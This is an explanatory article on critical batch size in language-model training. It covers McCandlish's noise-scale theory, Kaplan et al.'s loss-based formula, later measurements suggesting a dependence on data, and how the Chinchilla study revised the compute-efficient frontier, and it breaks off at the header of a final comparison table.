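# Kaplan et al.'s critical batch size relation and the compute-efficient training frontier

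## How batch size trades training steps against data

The critical batch size of a neural network is the amount of data per training step beyond which adding more brings diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula that gives this size for a language model from its prediction error alone, and used the formula to estimate the least computation and the fewest training steps needed to reach a given error. Both estimates rest on a theory of noisy gradients that McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) developed in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*.

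### Loss, steps and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, units of about a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, L, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens and measured in nats. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5%.

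Training adjusts the model's N parameters to reduce the loss. Each step uses a batch of B tokens to compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The step then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far. A run of S steps processes BS tokens.

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, so a prediction costs about 2N operations. Computing the gradient costs about twice that again. The total is 6N operations per token, and the compute for a whole run is

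C ≈ 6NBS.

Kaplan and colleagues exclude embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) from the parameter count N. They measure compute in petaflop-days (PF-days), each equal to 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Their standard training run had 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, which takes about 14 PF-days for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Within a training step, a thousand chips can each process a thousandth of the batch and average their gradients at the end. But no chip can start the next step until it has the parameters produced by the current one. Extra hardware therefore can't shorten a run below the number of steps times the time one step takes. Total compute depends on the number of tokens, because each token takes 6N operations regardless of batch size.

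Many relations in this field are power laws, y ∝ x^a, in which multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, Kaplan and colleagues find that when model size is the only limit, loss falls as N^−0.076, so doubling the number of parameters N multiplies the loss by 0.95. Their formula for the critical batch size is a power law in the loss.

### The gain from one noisy step

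The gradient from a batch estimates the true gradient, G, which is an average over all the text the model might see. The estimate is noisy because a batch samples only a little of that text. McCandlish and colleagues base their argument on how much this noise hinders training.

Start with the loss near the current parameters θ. Moving a distance ε against some direction V changes it, to second order, to

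L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ε² VᵀHV.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. The middle term is the improvement from going downhill, and the last term is the penalty for going so far that the slope has changed. If the step uses the true gradient (V = G), the best step size is ε_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG), and the loss falls by ΔL_max = ½|G|⁴/(GᵀHG).

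Now put the batch estimate in place of G. Its average is still G, but it scatters around G with covariance Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The expected loss after the step becomes

L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The downhill term has not changed, since noise averages out of it. The penalty has grown, because random sideways movement on a curved surface costs something on average. The best response is a shorter step. Minimizing over ε gives

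ε_opt = ε_max/(1 + B_noise/B), with expected gain ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B),

where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG) is the gradient noise scale. If the batch is much smaller than B_noise, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step. If it is much larger, doubling it buys almost nothing. At B = B_noise a step makes half the progress of a noiseless one.

The Hessian of a large network is expensive to handle, so in practice people measure a simplified version. If the surface curved equally in every direction, H would cancel and leave

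B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²,

the total variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. This costs almost nothing to measure. The squared length of a batch gradient is on average |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so comparing it at two batch sizes yields both unknowns, and a run spread over several chips already has two batch sizes to compare: the share on each chip and the whole.

### From one step to a whole run

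A step at batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the progress of a noiseless step. Matching one noiseless step therefore takes 1 + B_noise/B real steps. Let S_min be the number of noiseless steps needed to reach some target loss, and let E_min be the sum of the noise scales met along the way. At a fixed batch size the run then needs S = S_min + E_min/B steps and E = BS = E_min + B·S_min units of data. With

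B_crit = E_min/S_min,

these become

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) and E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit),

and multiplying the two excesses together gives the trade-off curve in its usual form:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

S_min is the fewest steps that can reach the target, a limit approached with very large batches. E_min is the least data that can reach it, approached with very small batches. In this derivation, the critical batch size B_crit equals the noise scale averaged over the run. McCandlish and colleagues instead define B_crit by fitting the curve to actual training runs, so it can be measured separately from the noise scale and the agreement between the two can be tested.

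For language models, E is measured in tokens, so a run's compute is 6NE. A model of N parameters needs at least C_min = 6N·E_min of compute to reach the target, and a run at batch size B uses C_min(1 + B/B_crit).

A hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters needs at least 10 billion tokens and at least 10,000 steps to reach a certain loss. Its critical batch size is 1 million tokens, and its C_min is 0.69 PF-days. The example assumes there are always enough chips to finish a step in one second.

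| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens | Compute | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion | 0.76 PF-days | 31 hours |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion | 1.4 PF-days | 5.6 hours |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion | 7.6 PF-days | 3.1 hours |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times the compute. Raising it further, to ten times the critical size, cuts steps by only a factor of 1.8 and uses 5.5 times the compute. Training at B_crit takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum compute. That is a reasonable compromise for someone who cares about time and money about equally, but the theory doesn't make it the right choice for everyone.

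### The 2018 experiments

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, image generators, a language model, seven Atari games and the video game Dota 2. For each task they trained at a range of batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each one, recorded the steps and examples needed to reach a series of targets, and fitted the curve, which matched well in most cases. The critical batch sizes ranged from about 20 images, for a small autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures), to over 10 million observations, for the full five-against-five version of Dota. The Dota figure is less certain than the rest because they lacked the resources for that sweep and used the batch size of OpenAI's Dota team as a lower bound.

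The simplified noise scale predicted these sizes only to an order of magnitude. For the language model, it averaged 150,000 tokens over a run, against a measured critical size of 100,000. For a classifier of house-number photographs, it was 4,000 images against a measured 500, and for an autoencoder on the same photographs, it was 2 against a measured 40. This pattern remained unexplained. The predictions are still impressive across tasks whose critical sizes differ by a factor of a million, but less so for planning a single run. Someone who trains at an estimated critical size that is ten times too high will use eleven times the minimum data instead of the expected two times.

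Two further findings matter for Kaplan and colleagues' later work. First, the noise scale rose during training, typically by a factor of ten or more, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays roughly constant. A critical batch size therefore always applies to a particular target loss. Second, at a given loss, the noise scale hardly depended on model size. McCandlish and colleagues found this by comparing language models of three widths, all LSTMs (a recurrent design that predates transformers). Larger models ended up with larger noise scales only because they reached lower losses. The weak dependence on model size is roughly what one would expect, because tr(Σ) and |G|² are both sums over all the parameters, so the number of parameters cancels in the ratio.

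Three LSTMs are weak evidence for a general rule. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of noise-scale measurements, has since shown the same rough agreement in transformer language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. That evidence is about the noise scale, though, and how well the noise scale tracks the measured critical batch size in modern language models is a separate and more contested question.

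### What the derivation assumes

McCandlish and colleagues were frank that the derivation contains "many unfounded assumptions", and they listed the main ones.

The derivation is greedy because it optimizes each step separately, which may not give the best overall route. Following an accurate gradient and searching along it for the ideal step size every time gave good progress for a few steps, then little more. In ordinary training, updates settled at about twice the length that would lower the loss most. On a quadratic surface, a step of twice the ideal length doesn't lower the loss at all, so the formula for the gain per step cannot be literally true of real training. The formula still seems to hold for the relative speed of training at different batch sizes, which is all the trade-off curve requires.

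The simplified noise scale also assumes good conditioning, meaning that the loss surface curves about equally in all directions, but real loss surfaces don't. The expansion also stops at second order, which the authors considered a smaller problem because individual updates are short.

The derivation also assumes that the learning rate is ideal at every batch size, and the measured noise scale is very sensitive to the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 for part of a run, the noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then fell back when they restored the settings. A measurement from a badly tuned run is therefore nearly useless. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, objects more generally that only strong assumptions justify using gradient noise as a proxy for the critical batch size. *Supercharging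 Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simplified version only as a useful intuition.

The theory describes training loss and does not cover generalization, the model's performance on data it was not trained on. This omission matters less for language models than for most others. They usually train on each token at most once, so training loss and test loss estimate the same thing.

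### Very small batches

The formula E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit) implies that a smaller batch always needs less data, so the run that needs the least data would use the smallest possible batch. McCandlish and colleagues already saw exceptions in some of the Atari games, where very small batches did worse than the formula predicts. They suspected that other settings, such as momentum, were the cause.

Later work on language models found the same thing more clearly. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained six models of 5 million to 221 million parameters in 642 runs, varying batch size and learning rate together. Each model size had an optimal batch size, which gave the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens, and smaller batches gave higher loss. This optimal batch size differs from the critical one, and under the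 2018 theory it would be the smallest batch available. Their fitted optimum rises from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to about 520,000 for one with 220 million parameters.

In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues trained about 400 models at the chip company Cerebras and report that the trade-off curve fits well except at very small batches. Their 610-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, did best with a batch of 252 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, reaching a loss of 2.563. At 63 sequences the loss was higher, at 2.595, and they say they are unsure why.

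One possible explanation is incomplete tuning. Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each component of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. A setting called β2 controls how many steps back that average reaches. At the common value of 0.95, a gradient's influence halves every 13 or 14 steps. That is about 7 million tokens at half a million tokens per step, but only about 14,000 at a thousand tokens per step, which makes the average very noisy. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) also concludes, from theory, that smaller batches need a larger β2. Porian and colleagues found that raising β2 to 0.99 or 0.999 did improve their small-batch runs. Bergsma and colleagues left β2 alone and tuned weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. This lowered the loss at 63 sequences to 2.579, halving the penalty. The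 remaining 0.016 is small but probably real, since repeat runs of their 111-million-parameter model differed by less than 0.003.

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, arguing that the whole effect is an artefact. They hold β2's memory fixed in tokens by replacing β2 with β2^(B′/B) when the batch changes from B to B′. When they reran an earlier experiment in which small batches had done badly, changing only β2 by this rule closed the gap. With a 124-million-parameter model and a separately tuned learning rate, a batch of one sequence matched a batch of 512. At 1.3 billion parameters, the single-sequence batch did better, but the baseline used default settings that they lacked the resources to tune, so the smaller experiment is better evidence.

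The three sets of results are more consistent than they first appear. Porian and colleagues tuned β2 and held weight decay fixed, while Bergsma and colleagues tuned weight decay and held β2 fixed. Both still found a penalty for small batches. Marek and colleagues found no penalty in their single-sequence runs, where they rescaled β2 and also turned off weight decay. Tuning probably explains most of the small-batch penalty, at least up to about a billion parameters, though none of the three studies varied both settings systematically on the same models.

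This doesn't explain every result. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that growing the batch during a run gave a lower loss than either a small or a large fixed batch, in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Under the 2018 theory, a growing batch can help, but it can't use data more efficiently than a sufficiently small fixed batch. When a model sees the same text many times, the optimal batch size has another cause. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds an optimum even after tuning the learning rate and weight decay, because the extra steps at smaller batch sizes cause overfitting, lowering the training loss without improving performance on held-out text.

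E_min and C_min are both extrapolated from the small-batch end of the curve, where the fit is worst. If the small-batch penalty is real, no run of that model reaches them. If it comes from tuning, a run can get close, but only with settings that Kaplan and colleagues did not use. Large training runs never use batches that small, because most of the chips would sit idle.

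## Does the loss alone determine the critical batch size?

McCandlish and colleagues measured a separate critical batch size for each task and each target loss. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues put a single formula in place of the separate measurements:

B_crit(L) = B\*/L^(1/α_B), with B\* ≈ 2 × 10^8 tokens and α_B ≈ 0.21.

The exponent 1/α_B is about 4.8, so the critical batch size roughly doubles for each 13% fall in loss. Loss is the only variable in the formula, so two models with the same loss have the same predicted critical batch size, regardless of their size or how much text each needed to reach that loss.

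### The measurement

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers of two sizes at a range of batch sizes. For each of many loss values, they estimated the critical batch size by fitting the trade-off curve from the 2018 theory to the steps and tokens that the runs needed to reach that loss. The critical batch sizes for both models followed the same power law in the loss. The gradient noise scale roughly agreed with these direct measurements, but all the later calculations in the paper use the measurements.

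Kaplan and colleagues chose a power law in L partly for convenience. In theory the noise scale, which rises as the gradient shrinks, should grow without limit as a model approaches the lowest possible loss. That loss is the entropy of text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model, and it is above zero. The team didn't know its value and saw no sign that their models were getting close to it, so they used a formula that diverges at zero loss instead.

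The choice of formula hardly matters at ordinary losses. Suppose the entropy of text is 1.7 nats per token, a rough and very uncertain estimate from the same paper. A formula proportional to 1/(L − 1.7)^2.1, which diverges at 1.7, can match Kaplan's exactly at losses of 4 and 2.5, and to within about 15% in between. But at a loss of 2, Kaplan's formula gives a critical batch size of 7.7 million tokens and the alternative gives 21 million. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they were "not especially confident" in the formula far outside the losses they had explored.

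### Correcting for a fixed batch

They needed the formula because most of their runs used the same batch of 2^19 (524,288) tokens. Training at the critical size from the start wasn't a simple alternative, since that size depends on the target loss and so keeps moving. They corrected the results afterwards. For a run that reached loss L with compute C and S steps,

C_min = C/(1 + B/B_crit(L)) and S_min = S/(1 + B_crit(L)/B).

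With the slightly more precise value B\* = 2.1 × 10^8, the corrections are as follows.

| Loss (nats) | B_crit (tokens) | C_min as a share of compute spent | S_min as a share of steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 million | 35% | 65% |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 68% | 32% |
| 2.5 | 2.7 million | 84% | 16% |

At a loss of 4, a batch of half a million tokens is well above the critical size, and nearly two thirds of the compute goes to reducing the number of training steps. At a loss of 2.5, the same batch is well below the critical size, so it wastes little compute but takes six times the minimum number of steps. The compute correction is therefore largest for weak models, and this unevenness changes the estimate of the best model size for a given budget.

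An error in the formula matters most where the correction is large. If the true critical batch size at a loss of 2.5 were half or double the formula's value, C_min would be 72% or 91% of the compute spent, fairly close to the original 84%, but S_min would be 28% or 9% of the steps taken, instead of 16%. At a loss of 4, the compute estimate is the more sensitive one, and the same errors would put C_min at 21% or 52% of the compute spent.

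### Loss or data?

The formula assumes that the critical batch size depends on the loss, and that model size makes no further difference once the loss is fixed. Scans of two models are some evidence that model size doesn't matter at a given loss, but much weaker evidence that loss is the right variable. Within any run, the loss falls as the model processes more data, so a critical batch size that depended on the amount of data processed would also rise as the loss fell.

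To tell the two apart, one has to compare models that reached the same loss with different amounts of data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes a formula for this purpose, which Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to training runs from the 2022 Chinchilla study:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366,

where D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 16 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3, and a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 billion. Kaplan's relation gives both the same critical batch size. If the critical size instead grew roughly as the square root of D, the smaller model's would be more than two and a half times as large. At a loss of 4 the gap would be only about 1.4 times, which would be easy to miss in a comparison of two models.

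In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training data separately. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and tuned the learning rate, momentum and other settings. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup and evaluated a running average of the parameters, so they could continue each run until it reached its target loss without fixing its length in advance.

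With the data held at about 3 billion tokens, the critical batch size grew only as N^0.087, so a model eight times larger had a critical batch size about 20% larger. When they held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from about a quarter to four times the usual amount, the critical batch size rose clearly, with a fit of 22.91·D^0.47 tokens. They also explain the weak dependence on model size theoretically. As a network becomes very wide, its training dynamics stop depending on its width, so its critical batch size should stop changing too.

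Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the size at which training needs 20% more data than it would with a small batch, while the definition used here sets the threshold at 100% more. On the trade-off curve, their critical size is a fifth of B_crit, so their formula has to be multiplied by five, giving about 115·D^0.47, before it can be compared with Kaplan's.

Bergsma and colleagues found nearly the same law with a different method. They used an ordinary decaying learning rate, so a run's loss was only meaningful at its end. For each model size and batch size, they therefore trained on several amounts of data, fitted a curve of final loss against data, and read off how many tokens each batch size would need to reach a given loss. They then obtained E_min and B_crit from the trade-off curve. Their formula puts B_crit at about 96·E_min^0.462 tokens. When E_min is 10 billion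 tokens, this gives 4 million, compared with nearly 6 million from Zhang and colleagues' converted formula, but the exponents are almost the same. Since the two groups used different text, context lengths, learning-rate schedules and weight decay, this is fairly good evidence for something close to a square-root law. Refitting with the larger runs included raised Bergsma's exponent to around 0.5.

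The largest test used a model with 3.3 billion parameters, for which a full set of scans would have cost too much. Bergsma and colleagues trained it once on 23 tokens per parameter with a batch of 2,016 sequences, and once on 30 tokens per parameter with a batch of 4,032. The final losses were almost equal, at 2.1688 and 2.1695. So the larger batch needed 30/23 times the data for the same result, and

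(1 + 4032/B_crit)/(1 + 2016/B_crit) = 30/23

gives a B_crit of about 4,610 sequences, or 9.4 million tokens. Their formula gives about 8.7 million for the same case. Kaplan's gives 5.3 million at that loss. Being wrong by less than a factor of two is respectable for an extrapolation that Kaplan and colleagues themselves distrusted, although losses on different collections of text are not strictly comparable.

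The clearer evidence against Kaplan's relation is that Bergsma's critical batch sizes do not all fall on one line when plotted against loss. Points from models of the same size lie roughly on one line, and so do points with the same number of tokens per parameter, but the lines for different groups run side by side.

A law in data would produce this pattern. For a fixed model size, the loss formula above reduces to a constant plus a term in D, so each loss corresponds to exactly one amount of data, and a formula in either variable can be rewritten in the other. The same is true if model size and data grow in a fixed ratio. With 1 billion parameters and a critical batch size proportional to D^0.47, a 1% fall in loss from 3 nats raises the critical batch size by about 4.7%, while Kaplan's exponent gives 4.8%. They agree this closely partly by luck, because the same calculation gives 2.8% at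 a loss of 4 and almost 10% at 2.5. Still, measurements over a limited range could look like a power law in the loss.

The amount of data may not fully determine the critical batch size either. In Bergsma's results, the critical sizes for the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, fell below the general trend as the tokens per parameter increased. A dependence on loss would have this effect, since the loss of a small model barely changes late in a very long run. A formula with both data and loss might fit better than one with either alone, but the deviation is small compared with the spread between the lines on the loss plot.

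### The critical size at one moment

All these measurements give the fixed batch size that, used from the first step of a run, doubles the data needed to reach a target. The local critical batch size, by contrast, is how large a batch a half-trained model can use from that point on. If it rises during training, the value for the whole run will be lower, because the whole run includes the early steps at which only small batches were useful.

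*Critical Batch Size Revisited* measured the local critical batch size in OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two language models with public training data and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, the team trained several copies of the model on 2 billion more tokens, each with a different batch size and a learning rate scaled by the square root of that batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller one. It started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The two models followed similar curves.

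The tolerance of 0.01 is generous. By the loss formula above, after a model has seen 500 billion tokens, another 2 billion would lower its loss by well under 0.001, so a copy that learned more slowly because its batch was too large would still pass the test. Late in training, the test seems to detect mainly whether the larger batch and learning rate do harm, so the 17-million-token figure is not directly comparable with a B_crit from the trade-off curve.

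The same checkpoints had gradient noise scales several orders of magnitude below the measured critical batch sizes, and for the 7B model the trend over training also looked different. The generous tolerance might explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. This mismatch is a serious problem for anyone who sets a batch size from the noise scale. It matters less for Kaplan's formula, which Kaplan and colleagues fitted to directly measured critical sizes. But it weakens their reason for expecting the critical size to diverge as the loss approaches the entropy of text, because they assumed that the critical size would track the noise scale.

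A levelling-off would also be hard to reconcile with the whole-run results. If the local size grows as the square root of the tokens processed, its average over a run is two thirds of its final value and grows as the square root of the run's length, as Zhang's and Bergsma's results require. If the local size stops growing, the average must eventually level off too. The OLMo team discuss this conflict without resolving it. It may be smaller than it sounds, since for practical purposes they take the 1B model's local size to reach 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens and 4,096 after 503 billion. The size therefore doubles while the data triples, which is slightly faster than a square-root law, so any plateau must begin late.

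They used those two readings to train a new 1B model, starting with a batch of 1,024 documents and doubling it at each point. This took 43% fewer steps than a run that stayed at 1,024 and finished with a slightly lower training loss, 2.543 against 2.549. Another run used 4,096 documents throughout and took 75% fewer steps than the small-batch run. It finished at 2.551, so close to the small-batch run that the benefit of starting small is hard to see in the loss. On the answers to standard test questions, the small-batch run did best and the large-batch run worst.

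### Learning-rate schedules and the 2026 formulas

Many recent models use a schedule that raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run, and lowers it at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the trade-off curve does not hold while the learning rate is constant. They trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Small batches reached high losses with less data than large ones, as the 2018 theory predicts, but they needed more data than large ones to reach lower losses.

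The 2018 derivation of the noise scale suggests why, because it shortens the step for small batches so that they can always lower the loss. If the step size ε is instead small and fixed, and the loss surface curves equally in all directions with curvature 1, progress stops once the batch size falls to about ½ε·B_noise. Since the noise scale rises during training, a batch size that worked early on eventually stops lowering the loss. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the critical batch size with the minimum batch size that can reach a given loss and the optimal batch size that reaches it with the least data, both of which rose as the loss fell.

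They conclude that critical batch size theory doesn't apply to this kind of schedule, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion. They tested only one learning rate, 6 × 10^−4, at every batch size, while the theory assumes the best learning rate for each. The constant schedule itself doesn't seem to be the problem, because Zhang and colleagues also used one, with tuned settings and averaged parameters, and found critical batch sizes of the usual kind. According to Bergsma and colleagues, so did the early work on critical batch sizes. The finding still matters in practice because someone who changes the batch size without retuning will see the crossing curves.

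Schaipp takes another approach and builds batch size B and steps S into the loss formula itself:

L = E₀ + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ.

He fitted this to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and steps from a public dataset, using the best learning rate for each. When the total data D = BS is fixed, a larger batch shrinks the third term and enlarges the fourth, so an intermediate batch size is optimal. This optimum is 0.67·D^0.57 tokens, or about 0.3 million for a run of 10 billion tokens, which is less than a tenth of the critical size that Bergsma's formula gives. As in the account of Zhou and colleagues, a batch can also be too small to reach a given loss, because the batch-size term alone keeps the loss above that value.

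Schaipp reports that the number of steps needed at each batch size, for a target loss set by N and D, hardly changes with N but does change with D, in agreement with Zhang and colleagues. This is weaker support than it seems, because model size enters the formula only as a separate added term. When models are compared at a fixed D, each one's target loss already allows for its size, so the term nearly cancels and the formula almost guarantees a result independent of N. Schaipp also points out that the fit puts the irreducible loss E₀ at about zero, although text has positive entropy, and that it gives quite different optimal model sizes from a direct fit of the Chinchilla formula to the same data. The fit is better at describing how to divide a fixed amount of data into steps. It predicts the best batch sizes well even when Schaipp fits it to only two batch sizes for each combination of model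 and data.

If the amount of training data predicts the critical batch size better than the loss does, Kaplan's correction should be the same for all models trained on the same number of tokens at the same batch size. After 10,000 steps at a batch size of 2^19 tokens, every model has processed 5.2 billion tokens. Bergsma's formula then gives a critical batch size of about 2.8 million tokens, so C_min is 84% of the compute spent, whatever the model's loss. Kaplan's formula gives 35% for a model with a loss of 4 at that point and 68% for a model with a loss of 3.

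## The minimum-compute and minimum-step frontiers, and how Chinchilla revised them

Kaplan and colleagues used the corrected figures to work out how large a model should be, and for how many steps it should train, with a given amount of compute. The compute-efficient frontier is the set of these optimal choices across all compute budgets, together with the loss each achieves. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. This advice helped determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models, until a 2022 DeepMind study found that those models were far too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

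### Deriving the frontier

Kaplan and colleagues start from a formula that they fitted to their training curves:

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S,

with α_N ≈ 0.077, α_S ≈ 0.76, N_c ≈ 6.5 × 10^13 and S_c ≈ 2,100. The first term is the converged loss, which a model of N parameters would reach with unlimited training. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. It depends on the corrected number of steps, S_min.

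The minimum data E_min equals B_crit·S_min, so the minimum compute is C_min = 6N·B_crit·S_min. Solving for S_min and substituting gives

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (6N·B_crit(L)·S_c/C_min)^α_S.

With C_min fixed, a larger model lowers the first term but raises the second, because the budget then pays for fewer steps. At the best model size a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, and therefore leaves B_crit(L) unchanged too. Setting the derivative to zero gives

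α_N(N_c/N)^α_N = α_S(S_c/S_min)^α_S.

The second term is therefore α_N/α_S, or about 10%, of the first. Compute-efficient training stops when the loss is about 10% above the converged loss, whatever the budget. Researchers at the time usually trained much closer to convergence. Compared with training to within 2% of convergence, the efficient run reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

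Both terms are now fixed shares of the loss, so N grows as L^(−1/α_N) and S_min as L^(−1/α_S) when the target loss falls. The critical batch size grows as L^(−1/α_B). Compute is proportional to the product of all three, which means that loss falls as C_min^(−α_C), with

1/α_C = 1/α_S + 1/α_B + 1/α_N ≈ 1.3 + 4.8 + 13.0 = 19.1.

Dividing each part by the total gives the exponent for that quantity's growth with compute. For model size, the exponent is 13.0/19.1 = 0.68.

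| Quantity | Exponent from the formula | Exponent fitted to the runs | Value at 1 PF-day | Value at 10,000 PF-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size N | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.3 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Critical batch size (tokens) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 2 million | 18 million |
| Minimum steps S_min | 0.07 | 0.03 | 5,400 | 7,100 |

The last two columns use the fitted exponents. On this frontier, ten thousand times more compute raises the minimum number of steps by only about a third. This result is the least certain of the three because the exponent for steps is what remains after subtracting two much larger numbers from 1. A small error in the exponent for model size can double the exponent for steps or reduce it to zero. Kaplan and colleagues thought the true value might be zero.

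### What the batch relation contributes

Most of the data growth on this frontier comes from the critical batch size relation. If the critical batch size were constant, the 4.8 would drop out of the sum. Model size would then grow as C^0.91 and training data as only C^0.09, with the other fits unchanged. With the batch relation included, the formula gives C^0.32 for data. Ten thousand times more compute would then mean about 19 times as much text, rather than about twice as much.

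The correction had a similar effect on the measured trend. At the fixed batch of half a million tokens, the best model size grew as C^0.88, an exponent that Porian and colleagues take from one of the 2020 plots. After the correction it grew as C^0.73. The correction factor depends only on the loss, so it doesn't change which model reaches a given loss with the least compute. It does reduce the compute needed, most of all for weak models. The ratio between the compute budgets for losses of 2.5 and 4 is therefore 2.4 times larger after the correction. The same growth in model size is spread over a larger growth in compute, which lowers the exponent.

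This assumes that loss alone sets the critical batch size. If the critical size instead grows as D^0.47, as the later measurements suggest, the same algebra gives an exponent of 0.84 for model size and a stopping point 19% above the converged loss. These figures are rough, because changing the batch size relation would also change the S_min values behind the original fit, but they show that the frontier is sensitive to which relation is used.

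### Saving steps with a larger model

Missing the best model size by a moderate amount costs little. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size, N_eff, reaches the same loss for at most 20% more compute. The number of steps changes much more:

S/S_eff = [1 + (α_S/α_N)(1 − (N_eff/N)^α_N)]^(−1/α_S),

where S_eff is the number of steps at the optimal size. A model 2.2 times too large needs 45% fewer steps, for 2.2 × 0.55 ≈ 1.2 times the compute. A model of 0.6 times the optimal size needs nearly twice as many steps, but it is cheaper to use once trained.

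For a run already at the critical batch size, saving the same 45% by enlarging the batch would take 5.5 times the compute. The comparison somewhat overstates the larger model's advantage, since each of its steps takes longer unless it runs on more chips. The formula also fails for very large models, because they would finish training during the early phase, which the fitted curves don't describe.

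### The Chinchilla study

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best allocation of compute between model size and training tokens.

One method trained each model size with four different run lengths and picked out the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50. Another fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. This gave C^0.49. The remaining method fitted a formula to the final losses:

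L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is an estimate of the entropy of text, and A and B are constants (B is not the batch size). As in the earlier derivation, minimizing this loss for a fixed C = 6ND gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which came to C^0.46. By all three methods, model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

Batch size does not appear in this formula. Kaplan and colleagues calculated the amount of data from the number of steps and the batch size, each with its own fitted law. Hoffmann and colleagues chose batch sizes by existing rules of thumb and fitted the loss directly to the token count. Their fit doesn't give the number of steps a run needs, but an error in the critical batch size can't distort the allocation. The batch sizes they used still affect the losses in the fit.

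The 0.46 exponent was a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and refitted the formula. The original optimizer had stopped too early because the Chinchilla team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The corrected exponent is 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. The best ratio falls from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, in line with the other two methods.

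Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, so not all of the gain came from how compute was divided between parameters and tokens. Following the 2020 advice would have meant using that budget to train a model with more than 480 billion parameters, so Gopher did not closely follow it either.

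Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules more directly in a smaller experiment. With 10^21 operations (about 12 PF-days), they trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters to follow Kaplan and colleagues' rule and one of 2.80 billion to follow their own. Both used batches of half a million tokens and the same learning rate, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. If anything, the test favored the 2020 rule. A size of about 4.7 billion is right for a run at the critical batch size, where C_min is half the compute spent. At half a million tokens per batch, the rule calls for about 7 billion, which is even further from the 2.80 billion that gave the lower loss.

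### One budget under both rules

The two rules diverge as compute budgets grow. At 10,000 PF-days, near where Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to break down, they differ by a factor of about 13 in both model size and data.

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
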